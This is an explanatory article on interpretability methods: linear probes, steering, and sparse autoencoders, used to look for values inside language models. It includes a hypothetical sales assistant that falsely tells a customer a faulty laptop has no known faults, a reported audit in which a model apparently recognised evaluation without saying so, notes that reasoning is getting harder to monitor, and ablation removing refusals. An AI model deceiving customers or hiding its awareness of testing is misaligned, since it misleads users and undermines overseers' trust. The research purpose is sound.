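# Using sparse autoencoders to find the values represented inside language models

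## What would it mean for a language model to hold a value inside?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a large body of human writing, then train it further to be a helpful, honest assistant that avoids harm and treats people fairly. Researchers don't yet know how far anything inside the network corresponds to those values. They can study this with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the language model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which a person can name. They search these features for signs of what the model represents as good, right, preferred or worth pursuing.

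What counts as finding a value depends on what "value" means. A model can represent the concept of honesty without rating lies as bad, and it can rate lies as bad without that rating affecting whether it lies. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about how a model computes, and a few simple ways to measure and change its computations.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers, the embedding, which holds general information about that token and nothing about the words around it. The list then goes through a stack of layers. Attention layers add information from earlier tokens, and multi-layer perceptrons transform the information already in the list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) illustrates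 this with the word "bank", which could mean a financial institution or a riverbank until nearby words such as "water", "mud" and "fish" indicate a riverbank. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Activations at successive layers are closely related, because each layer takes its input from a running total and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the output of every layer so far. It does no processing itself, but layers pass information to later layers through it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions (numbers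 per token) in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

The architecture gives no reason to expect that one of those numbers stands for honesty and another for cruelty. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the coordinate system of the residual stream, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so individual coordinates have no special status. Researchers look instead at directions. A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Projecting an activation onto it (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products) gives a single number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

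The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions of this kind. If so, a text about a cat produces activations far along a "furriness" direction, and a text about a confession might produce activations far along an "honesty" direction. Models may also store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, a hypothesis known as superposition. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims that researchers often treat as one, and that a linearly represented concept need not be one-dimensional. For example, models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, which no single direction can capture because it takes two dimensions. Values such as fairness or loyalty may also need more than one dimension.

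### Reading a direction and changing it

The most common way to check whether activations carry some piece of information is to train a linear probe. A researcher collects activations h on many texts, labels each text (honest or dishonest, say), and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. If it also predicts the labels of texts not used in the fitting, the activations contain the information in a form that a very simple calculation can extract.

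A mean-difference vector needs no fitting at all. The researcher takes two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = mean(A) − mean(B)

Whatever the two sets share tends to cancel, so what v captures depends on which sets we contrast. If A holds honest answers and B holds lies, and the honest answers are also longer, then v is partly a vector for length.

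The same vector can serve to change the model's activity while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation, with a number α that sets the strength and the sign:

h' = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along that line. With u for the vector scaled to length one, the formula is:

h' = h − (h·u)u

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of h onto u is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering along u with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 times u and leaves only the part of h at right angles to u, (1.44, −1.08), whose projection is zero.

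Yao and colleagues show that probe weights and mean-difference vectors are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of the same length. If we rescale all activations so that the first coordinate is ten times larger, the first entry of the mean-difference vector also becomes ten times larger, but the first probe weight has to shrink to a tenth to keep giving the same predictions. In general, if every activation h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, the mean-difference vector v becomes Av, while the probe weights w become (A⁻¹)ᵀw. We use a probe to measure activations and a mean-difference vector to shift them, and converting one into the other requires assuming a particular way of measuring lengths and angles. A probe that detects dishonesty very well is therefore not automatically a good vector to steer with.

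Intervening on a model by adding a large vector can push its activations into states that ordinary text would never produce, so a change in output may not reveal how the model normally arrives at its answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, uses steering and ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not treat the results as proof that refusals ordinarily depend on it.

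### Concept, evaluation and motive

Suppose a retailer uses a language model as a sales assistant. The model's instructions include a sales target and an engineer's report of a battery fault in one laptop. When a customer asks what honesty requires of a salesperson, the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. When the customer describes a salesperson who hid a defect from a buyer, the assistant says that hiding it was wrong. The customer then asks whether the laptop with the battery fault has any known faults, and the assistant replies that it has none.

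The thoughtful answer suggests that the model has a value concept, meaning a representation of what a value such as honesty is. A model can have one without acting on it, much as a historian can understand chivalry without being chivalrous. The basic evidence for a value concept is a representation that can be read on new texts, preferably texts unlike those used to find it. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They took five moral themes from psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and built a mean-difference vector for each from short invented scenarios. They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by theme, without the labels, and measured each post's projection onto each vector. The projections separated posts with a given label from posts without it. A shared writing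 style is unlikely to explain this, because the scenarios were tidy and the posts were ordinary online talk.

Such a representation should also be specific. A direction that responds to honesty, kindness and good weather is more likely to track pleasantness than a value. Yu and colleagues guarded against one version of this problem by comparing moral scenarios with breaches of mere convention written in the same format.

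Some philosophers require more than readability before they call something a representation. As Beckmann and Queloz describe the worry, any system that predicts text well will contain quantities that correlate with things in the world, but correlating with a thing is not enough to be *about* it. The accounts they draw on also require the quantity to play a causal role in what the model does with the subject. This requirement is fair, but easy to misread when applied to values. If ablating an honesty direction made the sales assistant worse at explaining honesty, that would show that the model uses the concept, but not whether it tells the truth.

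An evaluative representation is a representation of how good or preferred an option is. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation from description using the example of an ice cream, which a model may represent as good (an evaluation) or as cold (a description). They add that the evaluation is relative to the model's current context, which matters because a model can speak as different personas, or characters, with different preferences. For the sales assistant, the question is whether its activations represent the false reply about the battery as bad when it gives that reply, and not only when a customer asks for a moral opinion.

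We can identify an evaluative representation by checking that it changes when the evaluation changes and the wording does not. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) came close to this test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. The researchers computed a vector for each of 171 emotion words by averaging activations over stories about that emotion and subtracting the average across all emotions. They then gave the model a sentence from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The projections onto the emotion vectors shifted with the dose, although almost every token stayed the same. A detector of alarming words could not have produced this shift, since the sentence contained none. The result falls short of showing a representation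 of good and bad, because an emotion concept can also reflect what the user is likely to feel.

A good test for the sales assistant is hard to design. One could keep the reply ("this laptop has no known faults") and change the engineer's report, so that the same words are true in one case and a lie in the other. But truth and goodness would then change together, so a representation of either would pass the test. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give a reason to worry about this in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements on contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Positions along this direction correlated with the model's verdicts at 0.89, which suggests that it represents approval. But when the model judged simple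 facts about alphabetical order, positions along the same direction correlated at 0.995 with positions along a separate direction for true and false statements. Lu and colleagues concluded that one axis carries both "what is good" and "what is true", and they named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

Steering along that axis could change the model's reasoning as well as its answer. For example, when pushed towards wrongly saying that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model would reason that *i* comes before *h*. A researcher who had found this axis through moral questions alone could easily have labelled it "goodness" and missed that it also governs agreement.

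A better test would hold the falsehood fixed and vary only whether it is objectionable. The assistant might give the same untrue reply to a real customer and to a colleague in a role-playing exercise where both know the facts. If the representation differs between the two cases, it tracks something closer to wrongness, and if it doesn't, "false" is the safer label.

A motivating value is a representation that helps determine the model's choices across situations. To show that a representation plays this role, researchers have to change it and see whether the choices change. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model, stopped it from refusing harmful requests but left its moral judgments almost unchanged. The model's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, not on most of the moral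 content it used to judge cases. The full causal test covers only this one model, and a related measurement on a model from the Llama family suggested that its refusals draw on moral content more broadly. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a model that judges an action to be wrong will not necessarily hold back from doing it.

In the shop example, the lie alone does not show that honesty plays no part in motivating the assistant. The representation that marks the reply as bad might influence the choice but be outweighed by the sales target. If so, strengthening it should make the assistant more likely to disclose the fault, and weakening it should make the assistant lie more often when there is less to gain. Alternatively, the representation might have no effect on the choice of reply. Moderate changes to it would then alter the assistant's opinions about salespeople but not what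 it tells customers. The two versions of the model behave identically in the conversation with the customer, but they would need different repairs.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors influence preferences. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from formatting tables to defrauding elderly people, and used the choices to give each activity a score like a chess player's Elo rating. Activity along the "blissful" vector correlated with that score at 0.71, and activity along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. Steering with "blissful" on the words describing an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotion vectors, those more strongly correlated with preference also had larger steering effects. This is good evidence that the vectors influence what the model says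 it would prefer. However, the model never had to carry out any of the activities, and the sales assistant example shows that a model's stated preference can have little bearing on what it does.

Varied situations also matter because a vector may change behaviour by a route that has little to do with the value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including achievement, conformity and benevolence. For each value they built two mean-difference vectors, one from answers in which the model expressed the value unprompted and one from answers it gave when instructed to hold that value. Steering with either vector raised the model's scores on a standard six-point values questionnaire, by an average of 1.74 points for the unprompted vectors and 2.21 for the prompted ones. After the researchers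 removed the part that each pair of vectors shared, the prompted vectors still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the unprompted ones raised them by only 0.47.

The remaining part of the prompted vectors strengthened instruction-following in general and even affected jailbreaking, where users use prompts to get around a model's safety training. On the questionnaire alone, a vector for obedience could have been mistaken for a vector for benevolence. Han and colleagues also tested their vectors on dilemmas in which values conflict and on material from real conversations. They capped the steering strength so that scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than five points. Without such a cap, a model's answers may change only because the model no longer works properly.

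### Why answers and behaviour leave the question open

Asking a model what it values is simple but unreliable, because developers train models to answer such questions well and the training data is full of people explaining their principles. We would expect a fluent statement about honesty both from a model with a motivating value and from one with only a value concept. Yu and colleagues review earlier work that documents this problem. Researchers have described "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, and "moral hypocrisy", in which its concrete judgments do not follow from the abstract principles it endorses.

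The model's behaviour is better evidence, but any finite record of it fits more than one explanation. An assistant that discloses every fault for a month may do so because honesty motivates it, because it is following an instruction, or because such answers earned high marks in training. These explanations predict different conduct only in situations that may not have come up yet. Testers can try to construct those situations, but the model may recognise the test, which makes its good conduct there weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Using a method that translates activations into written descriptions, the audit found cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated and did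 not say so.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives observers more evidence, but this evidence may be getting less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

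Internal measurements can distinguish between explanations that fit a model's behaviour so far equally well, and can do so before a situation arises in which the difference does harm. They cannot replace behavioural tests. A sceptic could fairly say that people ultimately care about behaviour, and that internal evidence depends on it. The labels used to train a probe come from texts and choices, and the only way to confirm that a value motivates a model is to see its choices change.

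This would help alignment work, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what drove the model's decision. An investigator studying the sales assistant would want to know whether the evaluation of the lie was missing, outweighed or disconnected, since further training on what honesty means would not help a model that already marks the lie as bad. Developers could also check whether a round of training had changed what drives the model's decisions or only what it says.

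Not every use requires the strongest of the three senses of "value". A monitor that flags lies as they happen could use an evaluative representation that has no influence on the model's choices, as long as that representation reliably changes when the model lies. To claim that training has made a model honest, researchers would need evidence from many kinds of situations that honesty is a motivating value for the model.

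To use a probe or a mean-difference vector, a researcher first has to name the value and collect labelled examples of it, whichever sense of holding a value they are testing. If the sales assistant's choices depend on something nobody thought to name, researchers using these methods won't look for it.

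## How does a sparse autoencoder split an activation into features?

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activations alone, so researchers don't have to name values or label examples beforehand. They name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons, the individual units inside a model's multi-layer perceptrons, are often hard to interpret. Each neuron outputs one number per token, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore can't reliably identify concepts such as honesty or cruelty by examining one neuron at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A high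 output from that neuron does not reveal which of the four the model is processing.

### Superposition

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. If a model stores its concepts as overlapping directions, each direction spans many neurons and each neuron contributes to many directions. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.03, positive or negative, so a concept present at strength 1 changes the reading of an unrelated concept by only about 0.03.

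These disturbances add up, typically to about 0.1 when ten concepts are present at once and to about 1, which is as large as the signal, when a thousand are. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at any one time. This seems true of text. A conversation about a faulty laptop, for example, involves batteries and perhaps honesty, but very few of the other concepts the model represents.

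Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose neurons have one meaning each by forcing the models to use very few neurons at a time, in some cases only one, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, either on or off. The model must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A but otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. Neurons can evidently be polysemantic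 without superposition, and researchers still dispute how much superposition explains and how much is gained by studying units other than neurons.

### From activation to features and back

The alternative is to leave the language model unchanged and analyse its activations afterwards. If each activation is roughly the sum of a few directions from a large set, the task is to find that set and identify which directions are present in each activation. This is an old mathematical problem called dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder solves it approximately, using an encoder and a decoder.

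The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is active:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here h is the activation. The matrix W_enc has one row of weights for each feature, and multiplying a feature's row by h gives that feature's score, as in a linear probe. The bias b_enc raises or lowers the score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result, f, lists the activation strength of every feature. The dictionary usually contains many more features than h has dimensions, so f is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero.

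The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

ĥ = Σ f_i d_i + b_dec

Each feature i adds its decoder direction d_i, multiplied by its strength f_i. The constant b_dec covers whatever all the activations have in common.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Minimising this error alone would not lead to meaningful features. If the activations were points in a plane, for instance, four features pointing right, left, up and down could rebuild every activation exactly, whatever the activations represented. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, so training favours descriptions that use few of them. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*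 (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that a high λ discards information about the activation, while a low λ leaves so many features active that the description is hard to interpret.

Training could halve the penalty without making anything sparser, by halving every f_i and doubling the length of every decoder direction d_i. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every d_i at length one.

The loss does not depend on what a feature means or on what the language model later does with the activation, so Bricken and colleagues could use a feature's effects on the model's output as an independent check on what the feature represents. They chose a simple encoder over more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms because a very powerful algorithm might recover information that the language model itself cannot extract. The encoder resembles a layer of the language model, so what it can extract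 should be closer to what the model can use.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows where this works and where it goes wrong. Take activations with two dimensions and a dictionary of three features, whose decoder directions lie 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

This is a small example of superposition, since a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights and has no biases, so each score is the dot product of h with one of those directions.

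Suppose only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, so that h = 2d₁ = (2, 0). The scores are 2, −1 and −1, where the two negative scores arise because the directions overlap. ReLU sets them to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0).

If feature 2 is also active, at strength 1, then h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.866). The score for feature 1 is 1.5, the score for feature 2 is 1.5 × (−0.5) + 0.866 × 0.866 = 0, and the score for feature 3 is −1.5. The code is therefore (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The encoder misses feature 2 and underestimates feature 1. The missing part of the activation, (0, 0.866), has a squared length of 0.75, which is a quarter of the activation's squared length of 3.

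The correct code, (2, 1, 0), would have rebuilt h exactly with the same decoder directions, so the error comes from the encoder. A trained encoder can do better because its weights do not have to equal the decoder directions. Weights of (1, 0.577) for feature 1 and (0, 1.155) for feature 2 give the correct scores, 2 and 1. But on 2d₁ + d₃ = (1.5, −0.866), the same weights give feature 1 a score of 1 instead of 2. Training tends to favor weights that work for combinations common in its data, at the expense of rare ones. A feature for honesty might therefore be scored correctly in essays about honesty but less accurately when it appears alongside a sales target.

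### Better ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also reduces the strength of those that remain, an effect called shrinkage. In the earlier example, where h = 2d₁, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is lowest at f₁ = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, training therefore gives the feature a strength of 1.8, although its true strength is 2.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their TopK version keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets all others to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone. This avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features without searching for the λ that produces it. At equal sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the original design, and its advantage grew with the size of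 the dictionary.

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), lets the number vary. It keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n activations, so k is only an average. One resulting dictionary used a single feature for some activations and more than 80 for others. Many of the activations with very few features came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. Outside training, a single fixed threshold replaces selection by batch, so that a token's features don't depend on unrelated tokens in the same batch. The experiments in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still use BatchTopK in this form.

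JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training. Scores above the threshold pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues designed this in *Jumping Ahead* (2024) to remove false weak activations without shrinking true ones, which plain ReLU cannot do. Suppose a feature scores 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of overlap with other directions. With plain ReLU, the feature would be weakly active in the second case. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false activation but also cuts the true one to 1.7. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged.

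JumpReLU also replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of active features, however strongly they activate. This makes training harder because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change how many features are active for a given token. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is then zero, so the usual method of following that slope can't adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the average loss over many activations does change smoothly with the threshold, and they estimate its slope from the activations whose scores fall close to the threshold.

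Matryoshka sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. Suppose the name "Lily" activates one feature for female names and another for that particular name, each at strength 1, and the two features' directions are at right angles. The L1 penalty is then proportional to 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions could give the same reconstruction at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty. Training therefore favours a combined "Lily" feature, and the general feature stops activating on that name, which researchers call absorption. When the general feature disappears and only specialised ones remain, they call it feature splitting.

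*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports this case in a model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate feature now responded to the name. Similarly, a general feature for dishonesty might fail to respond to dishonest sales talk, where someone auditing a sales assistant would need it.

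Their solution is to train several dictionaries of increasing size, nested like Russian dolls. The first m₁ features have to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first m₂ features, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

L = Σ_m ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

where ĥ_m uses only the first m features. (The full version adds a small term that keeps features from falling out of use.) The early features cannot rely on later, more specialised ones to fill gaps, so they have to stay general. In a test on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features, the general features of a standard autoencoder fell silent whenever a more specific one was active, while those of the Matryoshka version stayed active.

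Matryoshka training determines which features have to rebuild the activation, so researchers can combine it with BatchTopK or JumpReLU. It makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven designs on eight measures and found that the Matryoshka version did best on five of them at the usual levels of sparsity, even though TopK and BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately. Matryoshka training does not guarantee that two runs will find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

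### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point in the model. A transcoder describes what a multi-layer perceptron does with it. It has the same encoder and decoder, but its input is the activation that enters the perceptron, and its target is the perceptron's output:

L = ‖y − ŷ‖²

where y is the true output and ŷ is the sum of the active features' decoder directions. A sparsity rule applies as before.

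Transcoders are useful for tracing a computation through several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, note that if researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features in different layers become linear. Researchers can then calculate how much one feature contributed to another. In studying values, this could help show whether a feature that marks a reply as a lie contributes to the model's choice of reply.

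Some of what a perceptron does is close to linear. A "skip" transcoder handles that part with one extra matrix, leaving the features to describe the rest. But transcoders can be less faithful than autoencoders. In the original *Gemma Scope* (2024), replacing a perceptron's output with a transcoder's version harmed the language model's predictions more than replacing it with an autoencoder's reconstruction at the same sparsity.

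### The training recipe

Researchers first choose a place in the language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Researchers then run the language model on a large body of text and collect its activations there. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder on 40 billion tokens.

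McDougall and colleagues give a recent version of the remaining steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that their average squared length is one, because activations from different layers can differ in size by several orders of magnitude.
2. Give each decoder direction a random starting value of length one, and copy these directions into the encoder as its starting weights. After that, encoder and decoder change separately.
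3. Take a batch of 4,096 activations, compute the loss, adjust the weights to reduce it, and restore every decoder direction to length one. Repeat this with new batches.
4. Phase in the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 batches.

One variation on the L0 penalty penalises the squared difference between the number of active features and a chosen target. Adding a second penalty on features that are active very often eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

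A common problem in training is dead features, which stop responding to any text. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset dead features during training, pointing them at activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues added a small extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active features miss. They also copied the decoder into the encoder at the start of training. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million, compared with up to 90% in some of their tests without any remedy.

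Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on their small model, and most open dictionaries today have about 16,000 to 1 million features per layer. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, according to Gao and colleagues.

### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per token. It usually ranges from 20 to 200, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between different uses. A lower L0 often makes the features easier to interpret, but it makes the reconstruction worse.

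Variance explained measures how much of the variation between activations survives the reconstruction:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting h̄ scores 0. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average.

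The missing part might be unimportant noise or a small component that the model's behaviour depends on. To find out, researchers replace h with ĥ while the language model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They often report the result as "loss recovered", which is the fraction of the increase in loss caused by replacing h with zeros that is avoided by using ĥ instead. If a model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with zeros and reaches 2.2 with the reconstruction, the loss recovered is (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 97.5%.

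A high percentage of loss recovered can be misleading, because replacing the residual stream with zeros is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. The 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but Gao and colleagues calculated that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The features therefore missed part of what distinguishes GPT-4 from that weaker model, and some of what they missed could affect how GPT-4 makes choices.

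None of these numbers measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, but nobody would learn anything from it. Karvonen and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in real dictionaries, where better sparsity and reconstruction scores did not reliably lead to better results in practical tasks such as isolating a concept.

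### Writing and scoring labels

The features in a new dictionary have no labels. People can study a few by hand, as Templeton and colleagues did with one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Almost all the texts that activated it most strongly mentioned the bridge, while similar bridges and other tourist attractions also activated it more weakly. To label a whole dictionary, researchers use another language model.

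To label features automatically, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the model under study and its sparse autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked for a short description of the pattern. One feature was active in excerpts about returning, circling back, retreating and regression, and Llama described it as words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

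The choice of excerpts affects the label. If the model is given only the excerpts with the strongest activations, it tends to write a precise label that does not fit the weaker ones. Drawing excerpts evenly from all levels of strength can make the label too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on a random sample from a broad set of excerpts covered more of a feature's activity, but sometimes described the strongest cases less well.

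To score a label, researchers give it to a language model that cannot see the feature's activity and test how well the model can predict that activity. There are several versions of the test:

- **Simulation:** the model predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- **Detection:** the model decides which of a mixed set of excerpts activate the feature.
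- **Fuzzing:** the model sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

The test needs to include excerpts on which the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". It was labeled as responding to every use of "stop", and this label scored well on a test that gave little weight to false alarms. Similarly, a feature for the phrase "to be honest" could be mislabeled "honesty".

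Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues report in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) that the scores also depend on details of the procedure. Of the scores they tested, detection was the most stable and fuzzing the least reliable.

All three tests concern when a feature is active, so a good score mainly supports a claim about a value concept. Paulo and colleagues added a test of a feature's effects. They steer the model with the feature while it writes, then measure whether another language model assigns the feature's label a higher probability after reading the steered text than after reading ordinary text. This revealed features that the other tests handle badly, including one that made the model write words related to reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple pattern in common. But passing this test does not make a feature a motivating value.

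### Open dictionaries

Training a full set of dictionaries is expensive, so most researchers download existing ones. The openly available dictionaries cover smaller models that anyone can download. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are closed, so outsiders cannot run new texts through them to study their features.

Gemma Scope 2, from Google DeepMind, covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It includes JumpReLU autoencoders with Matryoshka training for the residual stream, attention outputs and perceptron outputs of every layer. Most dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and some at four selected layers of each model have about 1 million. The collection also includes transcoders, and crosscoders that learn one dictionary for several layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia,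 lets readers browse the features without programming. The team no longer prioritizes basic research on sparse autoencoders, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but it released the collection for others to use.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Each dictionary has between about 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Llama Scope is a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Llama Scope's autoencoders, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses its transcoders.

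When looking for values, it matters which version of a language model a dictionary describes. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. Their features could reveal how a model represents honesty in human writing, but may miss changes made by the later training. Gemma Scope 2 has a matching dictionary for the assistant version of every model. McDougall and colleagues made these by continuing to train the base models' dictionaries on conversations, with prompts from real users and replies from the Gemma assistants.

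## How are value-related features found among thousands or millions?

Suppose a researcher has a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of a language model and wants to know which, if any, relate to moral wrongdoing. Reading them all would take months. The usual shortcut is to write two sets of texts that differ in moral content, rank the features by how well they distinguish the two sets, and test the few dozen at the top. Most of the effort goes into writing the texts and testing the features, because features can rank highly for reasons unrelated to morality.

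### Writing the contrasting texts

Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, written in the same format. If they had compared stories about theft and cruelty with encyclopedia articles, features for crime, strong emotion and storytelling would all have separated the two sets. An invented pair in their style might describe a wedding guest who steals cash from the gift table and another who turns up in a swimsuit. The setting, length and tone match, and most people would disapprove of both guests, but only the thief wrongs somebody. The team expanded a published set of vignettes to about 200 scenarios for each moral theme and about 200 for social norms. They did not contrast one moral theme with another when searching for features, because features for both themes would then have affected the ranking.

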